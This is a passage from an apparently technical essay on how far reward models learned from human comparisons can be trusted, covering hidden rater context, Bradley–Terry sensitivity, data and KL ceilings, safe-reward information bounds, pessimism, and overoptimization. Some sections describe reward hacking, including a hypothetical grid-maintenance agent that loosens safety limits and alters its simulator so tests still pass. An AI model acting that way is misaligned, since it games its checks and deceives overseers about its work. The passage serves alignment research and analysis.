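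Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think his confidence means he has the winning cards. They argue that even if we watched her play when she knew Bob's cards, we would need many assumptions about people to interpret those hands too. They call these normative assumptions, and think humans can read one another because they share them.

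The same difficulty affects comparisons, since raters may have skimmed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by multiplying the true difference in reward by the rater's attention to the comparison, and the record reveals only the product. A 52% majority could mean a true difference of 0.08 points judged with full attention, or a difference of 8 points judged with one hundredth of full attention. A fluent answer with a serious hidden error may therefore look about as good as a correct one, however many people vote.

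### Raters who use different criteria

Pooling several people's judgments can hide the reasons for their choices, even if each person judges perfectly. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data, including who the rater was and which criterion they used.

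Suppose 60% of raters value completeness and rank three summaries long, medium, short. The other 40% value readability and rank them medium, short, long. If the record contains equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the pooled choices are:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Long against medium | Long wins 60% |
| Long against short | Long wins 60% |
| Medium against short | Medium wins 100% |

The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.5 for medium, 1.2 for long and 0 for short. No rater ranks the three in that order. The learned reward is also higher for medium than for long, although most raters chose long when comparing the two.

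This happens because the fit ranks options by their average rate of winning, which is 70% for medium and 60% for long. Social-choice theorists call that rule the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning follows it when context is hidden. The order of two options can therefore depend on what else is in the record. If the developers had never included the short summary, the long one would have ranked first. An optimizer given the learned reward would then write long summaries instead of medium ones, even though nobody's values had changed.

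### A two-point change that becomes fifty

Even when the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters well, it can turn tiny errors on comparisons in the record into large errors on new ones. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider options i, j and k. For example, i and j could be excellent answers and k a mediocre one. The record includes comparisons of i with k and of k with j, but none of i with j. Raters choose i over k 99% of the time and k over j 2% of the time.

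Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so the missing comparison follows from the other two:

s_i − s_j = log(P(i over k) / P(k over i)) + log(P(k over j) / P(j over k))

The recorded figures give 4.595 − 3.892 = 0.703, which means that raters should choose i over j 67% of the time. Now suppose two reward models both give k a 2% chance against j but learn slightly different probabilities for i over k:

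| | P(i over k) | s_i − s_k | s_k − s_j | s_i − s_j | Implied P(i over j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9999 | 9.210 | −3.892 | 5.318 | 0.9951 |
| Model B | 0.9801 | 3.897 | −3.892 | 0.005 | 0.5013 |

Xu and Kankanhalli point out that each model is within about one percentage point of the record on the pair it was trained on. On the untrained pair, Model A rates i as almost certainly better than j, while Model B rates them as equal. The models therefore differ by 2 percentage points on the trained pair but by 49 on the untrained one. This happens because log-odds change faster as probabilities approach 0 or 1. Moving from 98.01% to 99.99% takes more than 5 units of reward, whereas moving from 50% to 52% takes 0.08.

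If the model were exactly right and training were perfect, unlimited data would remove the problem, because the 99% would be exact. A small flaw in the model would bring it back. Suppose raters click at random 2% of the time and the model doesn't account for this. If they really prefer i over k 99.99% of the time and k over j about 1% of the time, the record will show 99% and 2%. The fitted model will then predict that they prefer i over j 67% of the time, when the real figure is 99%, and a billion more comparisons of the same two pairs won't correct the error.

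This especially affects strong optimizers, because an ordinary record often shows little about excellent options except that they beat mediocre ones. Xu and Kankanhalli also trained a real language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal was preferred to a second 99% of the time, and the first was never compared with the third. How often the second was preferred to the third varied between datasets. The model's preference between the first and third sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a fairly small change in the data. Not all jumps occurred where the formula predicts, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training. The experiment therefore supports the general warning better than the exact formula.

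### Which assumptions help, and whether data can test them

Developers can remove much of this ambiguity by collecting richer comparisons. A direct comparison of i and j would settle Xu and Kankanhalli's example. Xu and Kankanhalli also show that ranking three or more options at a time makes the fitted probabilities less sensitive, although each judgment takes more effort. Comparing individual outcomes resolves the ambiguity in the bus example, and data from several environments help in a similar way. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two records reduces ambiguity when each settles something the other leaves open, but they find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities. If developers record who made each judgment, they can fit a separate reward for each group, although they still have to decide how much each group should count.

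The Bradley–Terry assumption is testable. Xing shows that a single set of scores can reproduce the choices only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. For the model to hold in the example with i, j and k, raters would have to choose i over j 67% of the time. The choices among the three summaries fail the test, since the fitted scores predict that medium will beat long 58% of the time, but it does so 40% of the time. Xing also applied the test to human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models, and found that the sums around the loops differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

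Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If half of all raters rank summaries short, medium, long and the other half rank them the opposite way, every pair splits evenly and every loop adds up to zero. The fitted reward then gives length no weight, though length matters to every rater. A bias that all raters share, such as a preference for familiar formats, can also pass, because it affects the comparisons just as a reward would.

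Other kinds of data can help test assumptions about attention. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgments, Xing found that response times, unlike single choices, held information about the size of a difference. Developers could also give raters more time and see whether their choices change. Treating the slower choices as closer to the raters' values is another assumption, but a fairly modest one.

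No record of choices can test the assumption that people tend to choose what they value. If people instead valued the opposite and consistently chose against their values, they would make exactly the same choices, including the slow and careful ones. Few people would take that explanation seriously, and an engineer can rule it out in one line of code. Ordinary biases are harder to deal with this way, because someone has to decide whether a taste for confident prose is part of what readers value or an error in how they judge. People who agree about every choice in the record may still disagree about that.

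## How far a given number of judgments can carry an optimizer

A developer who has paid for a million comparisons, and is satisfied that they are the right kind, still has to decide how hard to optimize against them. Two mathematical results from 2026 help with this decision, unlike theorems about unlimited data. One sets an upper limit on the improvement that a given number of comparisons can support. The other sets the minimum information that a fixed reward must contain if an optimizer of unlimited ability is to pursue it safely.

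### A ceiling that rises slowly

Aouad and colleagues start from a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of suiting a given prompt, so p represents how far judgments carry over from one prompt to another. The record holds the results of M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy chooses responses independently of their reward, so their average reward is μ. The optimized policy can use the prompt and every comparison, but its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed K nats.

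However cleverly a policy uses the comparisons, its average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL budget sets the limit if K is the smaller of the two terms, and the record sets it otherwise.

The KL limit follows from a standard inequality. For any positive number t, t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t(R − μ)) under the reference policy, where R is the reward of the chosen response. With bell-curve rewards that logarithm is no more than t²σ²/2, so

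gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Setting t to √(2K)/σ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and it then equals σ√(2K).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The record gives the policy no information about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can pick the best of the judged responses that suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the size of the record matters only through its logarithm.

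| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.001 | Divergence at which the data become the limit, if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 1.5σ | 7.6 nats |
| 1 million | 5.4σ | 3.9σ | 14.5 nats |
| 1 billion | 6.5σ | 5.4σ | 21.4 nats |

The first thousand comparisons provide most of the improvement an optimizer can get from human judgments. They allow it to reach at most 3.9σ above the average response, a level that about one response in 20,000 reaches. Raising the limit one σ above its value for a million comparisons takes about 360 million comparisons.

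The record rarely limits weak optimization. Best-of-16 uses 1.8 nats, and even at p = 0.001, about 2,600 comparisons make the KL budget the tighter constraint. With p = 1 and a million comparisons, best-of-n would reach the data limit only at n of about five million. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

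They also show that a suitable record can come close to the ceiling. Their method takes √(2M) responses and compares every pair. A million comparisons cover 1,414 responses, and the best of 1,414 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.3σ above the mean. For very large records and budgets, the method gains at least 1/√2 of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the developer can rank responses by how often they win. The ceiling stays the same and the gain still grows at the same rate, though noisier labels can require a larger record before the gain reaches that rate.

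This method chooses pairs without using earlier results, as one would expect of a static record. If raters never made mistakes and the developer could choose each pair after seeing the previous answers, a knockout tournament with a million comparisons would find the best of 1,000,001 responses, about 4.9σ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

### Why the true reward levels off in this model

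In this model, the gain can stop growing without turning into a loss. The learned reward in the proof is each response's expected true reward given the comparisons, which is μ for a response that nobody judged. Any policy's average learned reward therefore equals its average true reward, so raising one can't lower the other. Once the optimizer has found the best judged response, further optimization has no effect.

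A real reward model might not give unjudged responses an average score. If it overrates a few of them enough, a strong optimizer will choose those, and its gain will fall from 3.3σ to zero. The gain won't fall below zero, because an unjudged response is on average as good as the reference policy's answers.

That last assumption is mild when the options are ordinary chatbot drafts, but much less safe for an optimizer that can make large changes to the world. If a typical unfamiliar option were 10σ worse than the way things are now, a billion comparisons could raise the expected result at most 6.5σ above that average, which is still 3.5σ worse than now.

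### A test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

To test whether real reward models follow the formula, Aouad and colleagues replaced human raters with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, which compared 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts from the Arena website. They then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding prompts to enlarge the record.

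Each reward model ranked 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each record size M, the researchers found the n at which best-of-n earned the highest gold reward, and plotted that peak against M. In the main run, which used the smallest reward models and error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) fitted ten such peaks with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

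This is good evidence that returns diminish steeply but weak evidence for the square root, because √(log M) and log M have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When scaled to agree at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of their total rise. The difference in fit was not statistically significant for the 0.6-billion-parameter models, though it was for both larger sizes when the labels were error-free. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the error-free ones, the smallest models fitted log M slightly better (0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-n).

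The fit also doesn't confirm the mechanism in the proof. In the theoretical model, a policy learns nothing about responses outside the record, but all the test prompts in the experiment were new, so the entire gain came from generalization. The formula represents generalization with a parameter, p, which the researchers did not measure. The gold rewards also followed a bell curve only approximately. On four prompts they examined, the rewards had longer tails on the bad side than on the good side.

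The researchers used no human raters and trained no policies. They either selected among answers that the reference policy had already written or reweighted those answers to imitate KL-penalized reinforcement learning, and the two methods gave similar results. They measured each gain at its peak, which they could locate because the gold reward model scored everything. A developer with a static record can't locate the peak, so the measured gains are what the record could have supported if the developer had stopped at exactly the right point.

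### The dispute over the square root of KL divergence

The other half of the formula, in which gain grows with √K, is older. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw roughly this pattern early in their 2022 overoptimization curves, and Mroueh and Nitsure later proved it as an upper bound for rewards whose extreme values are at least as rare as a bell curve's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) claims to disprove √K growth as a scaling law.

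Their replacement is exact. If π is the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence, then

gain = β × [KL(π from π_ref) + KL(π_ref from π)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which measures the distance in both directions. Because the optimal policy π reweights the reference policy's answers by e^(r/β), the logarithm of an answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref is r/β minus a constant. Averaging this logarithm under π gives one KL divergence, and averaging it under π_ref gives minus the other. Subtracting the second average from the first therefore gives the sum of the two divergences, and because the constant cancels, this sum equals the gain divided by β.

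The new formula and the old one agree when rewards are normally distributed. Optimization then shifts the mean reward by σ²/β, and the divergence K is σ²/(2β²) in each direction. The new formula multiplies the sum of the two divergences by β, which gives σ²/β. The old formula, σ√(2K), gives the same result. The new formula looks linear in the divergence, but β falls as the divergence grows.

When rewards don't follow a bell curve, the achievable gain can differ a good deal from what the bell-curve formula gives. If half of all answers score 1 and half score 0, the gain reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 0.69 nats. If scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the optimizer can gain 9 points at 6.7 nats, while the bell-curve formula gives 3.7. Monteiro Paes and colleagues are therefore right that √KL is not a universal law of reward gain. But they accept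 the earlier upper bound under its assumptions, and Aouad and colleagues' theorem assumes bell-curve rewards, for which √K is correct.

The exact formula also lets an engineer predict the best possible gain before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this gain equals a covariance, which the engineer can estimate from the reference policy's answers, usually with fewer than a thousand per prompt. They compared this limit with the gains from actual methods on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit for n up to 10,000, while two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short at every divergence tested. A KL budget therefore sets only an upper limit on how much reward a method gains.

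Those comparisons measured the reward that the methods were optimizing. When a learned reward differs from the true one, the damage depends on e^(error/β). Overrating an answer by one point multiplies its weight by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models shrinks the loss, assuming the models' errors average out to zero. They leave systematic bias, such as a shared tendency to overrate long answers, to future work.

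### How many bits a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) drops the assumption that unfamiliar options are about as good as the starting point. In the paper's model, a designer gives an agent a fixed reward function over outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. An outcome is the full history of what the agent observes, and each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1.

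A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways that leave little of value. In this framework, danger comes from competently pursuing the wrong objective, and catastrophe means an average true reward below a safety threshold v, which lies between the rewards in these two cases.

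Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum information that a reward must contain about the true reward if an agent that maximizes it is to reach the threshold on average:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

The base term b is the average true reward a capable agent would get by pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The attainability a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If some outcomes are more attainable than others, a is the value for the most attainable one.

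A toy case in the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0, and only a small fraction b are safe. The outcomes fall at random into 1/a groups. The environment will make only one group possible, but the designer must write the reward before learning which. The agent then takes the highest-scoring outcome in that group.

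For the agent to be safe half the time, the highest-scoring outcome has to be safe in about half the groups. By chance, it would be safe in only a fraction b of them. The bracket in the formula is the information needed to raise that probability from b to about half in one group. Since the groups are independent, getting one right doesn't help with the next, so the designer has to supply that much information 1/a times. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists what to do if the preferred outcomes turn out to be impossible.

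If the threshold is 0.5 and the base term is 0.01, the bracket comes to about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome is possible one time in a million, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward. A comparison with two possible answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer with no other source of information would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. If raters picked the wrong option at random 20% of the time, each comparison would supply at most 0.28 bits, and the minimum would rise to about 8.4 million.

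| Safety threshold | Base term | Attainability | Minimum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 210,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 740,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 million |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a thousand | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |

Making safe outcomes ten times rarer adds less than two million bits to the first row, but making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies the total by a thousand. A large company could collect a record of 2.3 million comparisons, which is about 36 times the size of the one in OpenAI's summarization project. A record of 2.3 billion would be too large to collect for most purposes. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends mainly on attainability, which nobody has measured.

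Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If its reward is based on power cuts and failed simulation tests, the agent might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could add a penalty for each trick after noticing it, but there would be too many possible tricks to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues roughly estimate that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

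The estimate of terabytes seems too pessimistic. On the paper's own interpretation of the formula, the bracketed term grows with the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe one in full. If one history in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. Terabytes would be needed only if safe histories were extremely rare, as they would be if nearly all conceivable histories were random noise, but ruling out noise doesn't require millions of human judgments.

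### What counts as a catastrophe

The base term depends on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which is difficult to know. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), calls that kind of definition problematic for this reason and proposes two other reference points.

The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. It includes both what they have built so far and what they would go on to build. The orthogonal value is the value of a history that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is the history whose probabilities the shortest computer program can describe, provided that they are independent of the true reward. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

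V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

A robot that breaks a vase leaves the world slightly below the baseline, so its η is close to 0. An η of 1 means the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary arrangement of matter.

The paper illustrates this with Minecraft, a block-building game. Suppose a player has spent years building a city. A world in which every block is random, or every cell contains air, takes only a few symbols of code to describe and contains no city. Such a world is much worse than the baseline, but better than what a malicious agent might build for a player who is afraid of spiders. The usual worry about AI is more about indifference to human preferences than hostility to them, so the orthogonal value matches it better than the worst case does.

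The same paper gives a simpler example with exact numbers, in which people have already moved a marker on a grid close to the square they like best. If they continue without an agent, the expected total reward is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the marker's present position and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that reduced the expected total to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

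Theorem 1, as stated above, uses the earlier definition. The change in definition makes no difference in the theorem's toy case, because any outcome chosen without regard to the true reward is safe with probability b. The two definitions could give different values for b in a realistic environment.

### How much generalization reduces the demand

The largest assumption in Theorem 1 is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. No reward model works like that. For example, a judgment that a power cut on Monday is bad also affects the model's estimate of how bad a power cut on Tuesday would be.

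Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes belong to known classes. Outcomes in the same class have the same true reward, and different classes are independent. The formula is the same, except that a is now the probability that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in a given class. They argue that this may not help much, because in a predictable environment similar outcomes may tend to be possible or impossible together. In the extreme case, the agent is no more likely to be able to bring about at least one outcome in a class than to be able to bring about any particular one.

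At the opposite extreme, each outcome is possible one time in a million, independently of the others in its class. With 1,000 outcomes in each class, a class is attainable about one time in a thousand, and the minimum in the example falls from 2.3 million bits to 2,300. With a million outcomes in each class, it falls to fewer than four bits.

Whether the demand is trivial or prohibitive thus depends on how broad the classes are and how many independent ways there are to reach each one. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers an enormous range of histories. The designer needs to specify little if the reward model treats them all as equivalent, but a great deal if it accepts only histories that closely resemble those in the record. Barnett and Grace, who expect learned values to generalize well, are in effect assuming that the classes are broad. The theorem doesn't refute them, but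 it shows how much their optimism depends on the reward model grouping outcomes as people would, including outcomes no one has seen.

A single outcome or class that is almost always attainable would also remove the multiplier. "The agent switches itself off and leaves everything alone" might be one. Marklund and colleagues define outcomes as complete histories, so switching off would lead to many different outcomes, but people might value most of them about equally. An agent with that objective would be safe but useless, so this exception helps only someone willing to give up the optimizer's benefits.

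### Which information counts

Some of the 2.3 million bits can come from sources other than comparisons. Marklund and colleagues count everything through which the designer's true reward influences the learned one, including the text used to pretrain a reward model, as far as that text bears on what the designer values. The figure of 2.3 million comparisons applies only to a reward model that starts with no relevant knowledge.

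Pretraining could easily supply that much information. A trillion words of text would be enough if they contained one useful bit per 430,000 words. Pretraining couldn't supply millions of terabytes, and the reward model couldn't store them, since a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters holds at most 14 gigabytes.

The theorem is a lower bound, so it can show that a record is too small but not that one is large enough. A reward model that meets the bound could still be unsafe, because it could contain a billion bits about polite conversation and none about the outcomes that a powerful agent would choose between.

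In the later paper, Marklund and colleagues note that the present state of the world is also evidence of human preferences, because people have spent a long time improving it. A vase standing on a table suggests that somebody wants it unbroken. An agent with a fixed reward for outcomes will learn about the vase, but this gives it no reason to change its reward.

The contingency plan is so long because the designer has to settle the reward in advance. In the toy case, the designer has to prepare for a million groups of outcomes, although only one will be possible. If the designer could wait until the agent had found out which one, 2.3 bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on objectives that keep learning, for example by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They don't prove that this would prevent a catastrophe, and the toy case leaves out the difficulty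 of explaining a complicated plan to the person who has to judge it.

Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between the theorem and present practice. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model doesn't search for the plan with the highest learned reward, and they leave the question of when it is safe to future work.

### Why a little optimization can still help

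Even a reward with far too little information for a perfect optimizer can be useful to a limited one. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. In their model, the agent starts from a set of plans that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment, and it incurs a KL penalty for favoring some of them over others. They prove that if those plans sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a learned reward and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than it would with no information.

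The proof uses a learned reward equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. As pressure rises from zero, the noise is as likely to favor a bad plan as a good one, so its effects cancel on average, leaving the true reward's small contribution. The agent's average result therefore improves at first, at a rate equal to that multiple times the variance in true value among the starting plans. If two equally likely plans are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the multiple is one-tenth, the initial rate is 0.001 per unit of pressure.

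The theorem guarantees only that some amount of optimization helps. It doesn't specify that amount, and the useful range could be very narrow. The designer would also have to find this range without seeing the true reward. The proof assumes that the noise is unrelated to what people value. If all the raters share a bias, even the first step of optimization could go in the wrong direction.

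## What theorems on pessimism and closeness to the data guarantee

Since a developer can't see when further optimization stops helping, theorists have looked for objectives that don't depend on stopping at the right moment. Two candidates are pessimism about options with little data and KL penalties for moving away from the reference policy. Theorists have proved theorems about both, but those about KL divergence are less reassuring.

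### One lucky comparison

Suppose raters compare option A with a baseline 1,000 times and choose A 600 times. They compare option B with the same baseline once and choose B. Under maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit Bradley–Terry scores, A gets log(600/400), or about 0.41, if the baseline is at 0. B has never lost, so a higher score for B always fits the record better. B therefore gets the highest score the developer allows, and an optimizer picks it.

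Ranking the options by their lower confidence bounds reverses the order. A's lower bound is 57%, because if raters' true rate of choosing A were below that, at least 600 wins would occur less than 5% of the time. B's is 5%, because an option that raters choose only one time in 20 still has a 5% chance of winning its only comparison. A pessimistic optimizer therefore picks A.

A million more comparisons of A wouldn't change the maximum likelihood estimate for B. The risk also grows with the number of barely tested options. If a record contains one comparison with the baseline for each of 1,000 options, and raters would choose each option over the baseline only 30% of the time, about 300 options will win and share the top score.

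*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that this failure can persist however large the record is. In a four-option example, an optimizer that maximizes the maximum-likelihood estimate of reward loses at least 0.1 points on average whenever the record has more than one comparison. A pessimistic optimizer's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

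### The error that pessimism removes

Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its average learned reward. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest learned reward, and π any policy the developer wants to compare it with. The loss from using π̂ instead of π is

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher learned reward than π̂. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learned reward underestimates π plus the amount by which it overestimates π̂. The overestimate is more dangerous, since the optimizer may have chosen π̂ because of it.

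If Ĵ is a valid lower bound for every policy, it can't overestimate π̂, so all that remains is the amount by which it underestimates π. That amount includes the deliberate deduction for uncertainty, which is small if the record contains plenty of data about π. In the example, any option a pessimistic optimizer picks has a lower bound of at least 57%, so if the bounds hold, its true win rate is at most three points below A's 60%.

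With pessimism, the learned reward only has to avoid overrating anything and be nearly right about one good policy. A similar guarantee without pessimism required it to be nearly right about every available option.

The bounds have to hold for all options at once. If each of 1,000 options has a 5% chance of breaking its bound, about 50 will. A developer can reduce the chance that any bound fails to 5% by using 99.995% bounds. This lowers the figure for A only to 54%, because stricter bounds make little difference where data are plentiful.

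### Competing with the best policy the record covers

Zhu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features of an answer. Their method finds every set of weights that fits the comparisons reasonably well, and scores each policy by the least favorable set. If the recorded pairs differ in every feature, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

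J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) × coverage term of π

The C is a constant, and γ depends on how widely the rewards can range. The coverage term is

‖Σ^(−1/2) (average features under π − v)‖

Σ records how much the compared answers differed in each feature, and v is a reference point, such as the features of a common answer. The coverage term is large when π relies on features that rarely differed between the answers raters compared. With the baseline as the reference point, the term is about 1 for A and 32 for B. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a guarantee against B as tight as the one against A would require about 1,000 times as many comparisons.

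The bound also depends on γ, which changes with the range of scores. If scores range from −5 to 5 instead of −1 to 1, the bound requires about 870 times as many comparisons for the same precision. This is because raters choose almost unanimously in many pairs when the range is wider, and it is hard to estimate from such choices how far apart two scores are.

Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any comparison policy, so it limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy that the record covers well. They also prove that no other method can improve on the worst case by more than a constant factor. The bound does not depend on how hard the optimizer searches, so if its assumptions hold, optimization can continue to the maximum without a collapse in true reward.

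These theorems guarantee safety relative to the record. If raters compared only mediocre answers, the result may be no better than the best of those. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of such theorems, notes that if the record has no coverage at all of a better policy, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

The most fragile assumption is that the true reward is among the functions the method considers. Suppose those functions are all linear in the number of words, the only feature. After 1,000 comparisons of summaries of 50 to 150 words, the lower bound on the reward per word is about 0.017 points. The pessimistic score therefore still rises with every word, and a 5,000-word text scores over 80 points more than a 100-word summary. Pessimism covers only uncertainty among the functions considered, so it doesn't allow for the possibility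 that extra words stop helping at some length. The developer could fix this by adding a separate feature for words beyond 150, but would have to think of it first. No recorded pair differs in that feature, so the deduction for uncertainty would be enormous.

A neural network learns its own features, so engineers have to approximate the method rather than apply it directly. Zhu and colleagues suggested that penalties for moving away from the original policy might be one such approximation, and they saw their analysis as justifying those penalties.

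### Why chi-squared penalties are stronger

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual KL penalty is too weak to produce pessimism. Overoptimization could occur because the record lacks the necessary information or because existing methods use it badly, and the paper concludes that the methods are at least partly responsible.

They measure coverage by averaging a probability ratio over the policy's own answers:

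C(π) = average of π(y)/π_ref(y)

The reference policy has a coefficient of 1. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers come from a certain set. A policy that gives only answers from that set, in the same relative proportions, has a coefficient of 100. The chi-squared divergence is the coefficient minus 1.

This number limits how badly a reward that is usually accurate can mislead an optimizer. By a standard inequality, the learned reward's average error under π is at most √C(π) times its root-mean-square error under the reference policy. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 points, a policy with a coefficient of 100 can be overrated by at most 1 point on average, and one with a coefficient of a million by at most 100 points. A penalty that grows with C(π) can therefore act as a deduction for uncertainty.

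Huang and colleagues apply this idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. Their version, χPO, adds the ratio itself to the logarithm, a one-line change to the code. *SquareχPO* (2025), a later extension, attributes the pessimism to this added term. DPO's guarantees require a record that covers every policy the optimizer might choose, whereas χPO's require good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match.

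The guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model. When raters' choices don't come from a single reward function, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that a record covering only one good policy is then not enough. A method that plays policies against each other can still work, but the record must cover more alternatives.

### When the record and the starting policy disagree

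χPO also assumes that the compared answers came from the reference policy. Developers often reuse comparisons of other models' answers, and Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show what can go wrong. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking caused by thin data. In Type I, a poor option looks good by luck, as B might. In Type II, a good option looks bad by luck, and training makes a good starting policy worse.

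For Type I, one constructed case has three options with rewards between 0 and 1. The best option is well covered, but a single chance win by a bad option can cause DPO, two of its variants, and χPO at low penalty strengths to fail. For any record of two or more comparisons, each method has at least a 1/(e(1 + e)) chance, or about 10%, of earning over 0.15 less reward than the best available policy. The 10% is the product of two probabilities. Bradley–Terry raters prefer an option worth 0 to an option worth 1 about 27% of the time, and an option expected to appear once in a long record appears exactly once about 37% of the time.

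Type II is a problem for pessimism. Suppose the starting policy always gives answer D, which raters would prefer to the baseline 90% of the time, but the record contains only one comparison of D, which D happened to lose. A pessimistic optimizer will switch to A, and the win rate will fall from 90% to 60%. The guarantee of matching the best well-covered option still holds, but users are worse off than if nobody had trained the system. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO, χPO and several related methods can lose more than 0.1 points this way, again with a probability of at least 10%, even when the starting policy is the best available.

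One method combines a pessimistic objective with a rule that gradually changes the labels of poorly supported comparisons until they stop affecting training. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on one chatbot benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. But a response that loses a single comparison may be unlucky or may really be worse, so the method has to trade the risk of trusting misleading comparisons against the risk of ignoring correct ones.

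### What a small KL divergence permits

A KL penalty limits the average logarithm of the probability ratio, which can stay small even when a few ratios are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much damage this allows when the learned reward is occasionally wrong by a very large amount.

Suppose that, for answers from the reference policy, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A new policy could give such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least 1,000 points to the average learned reward, and the KL divergence is

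0.001 × log(0.001/10^(−12)) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

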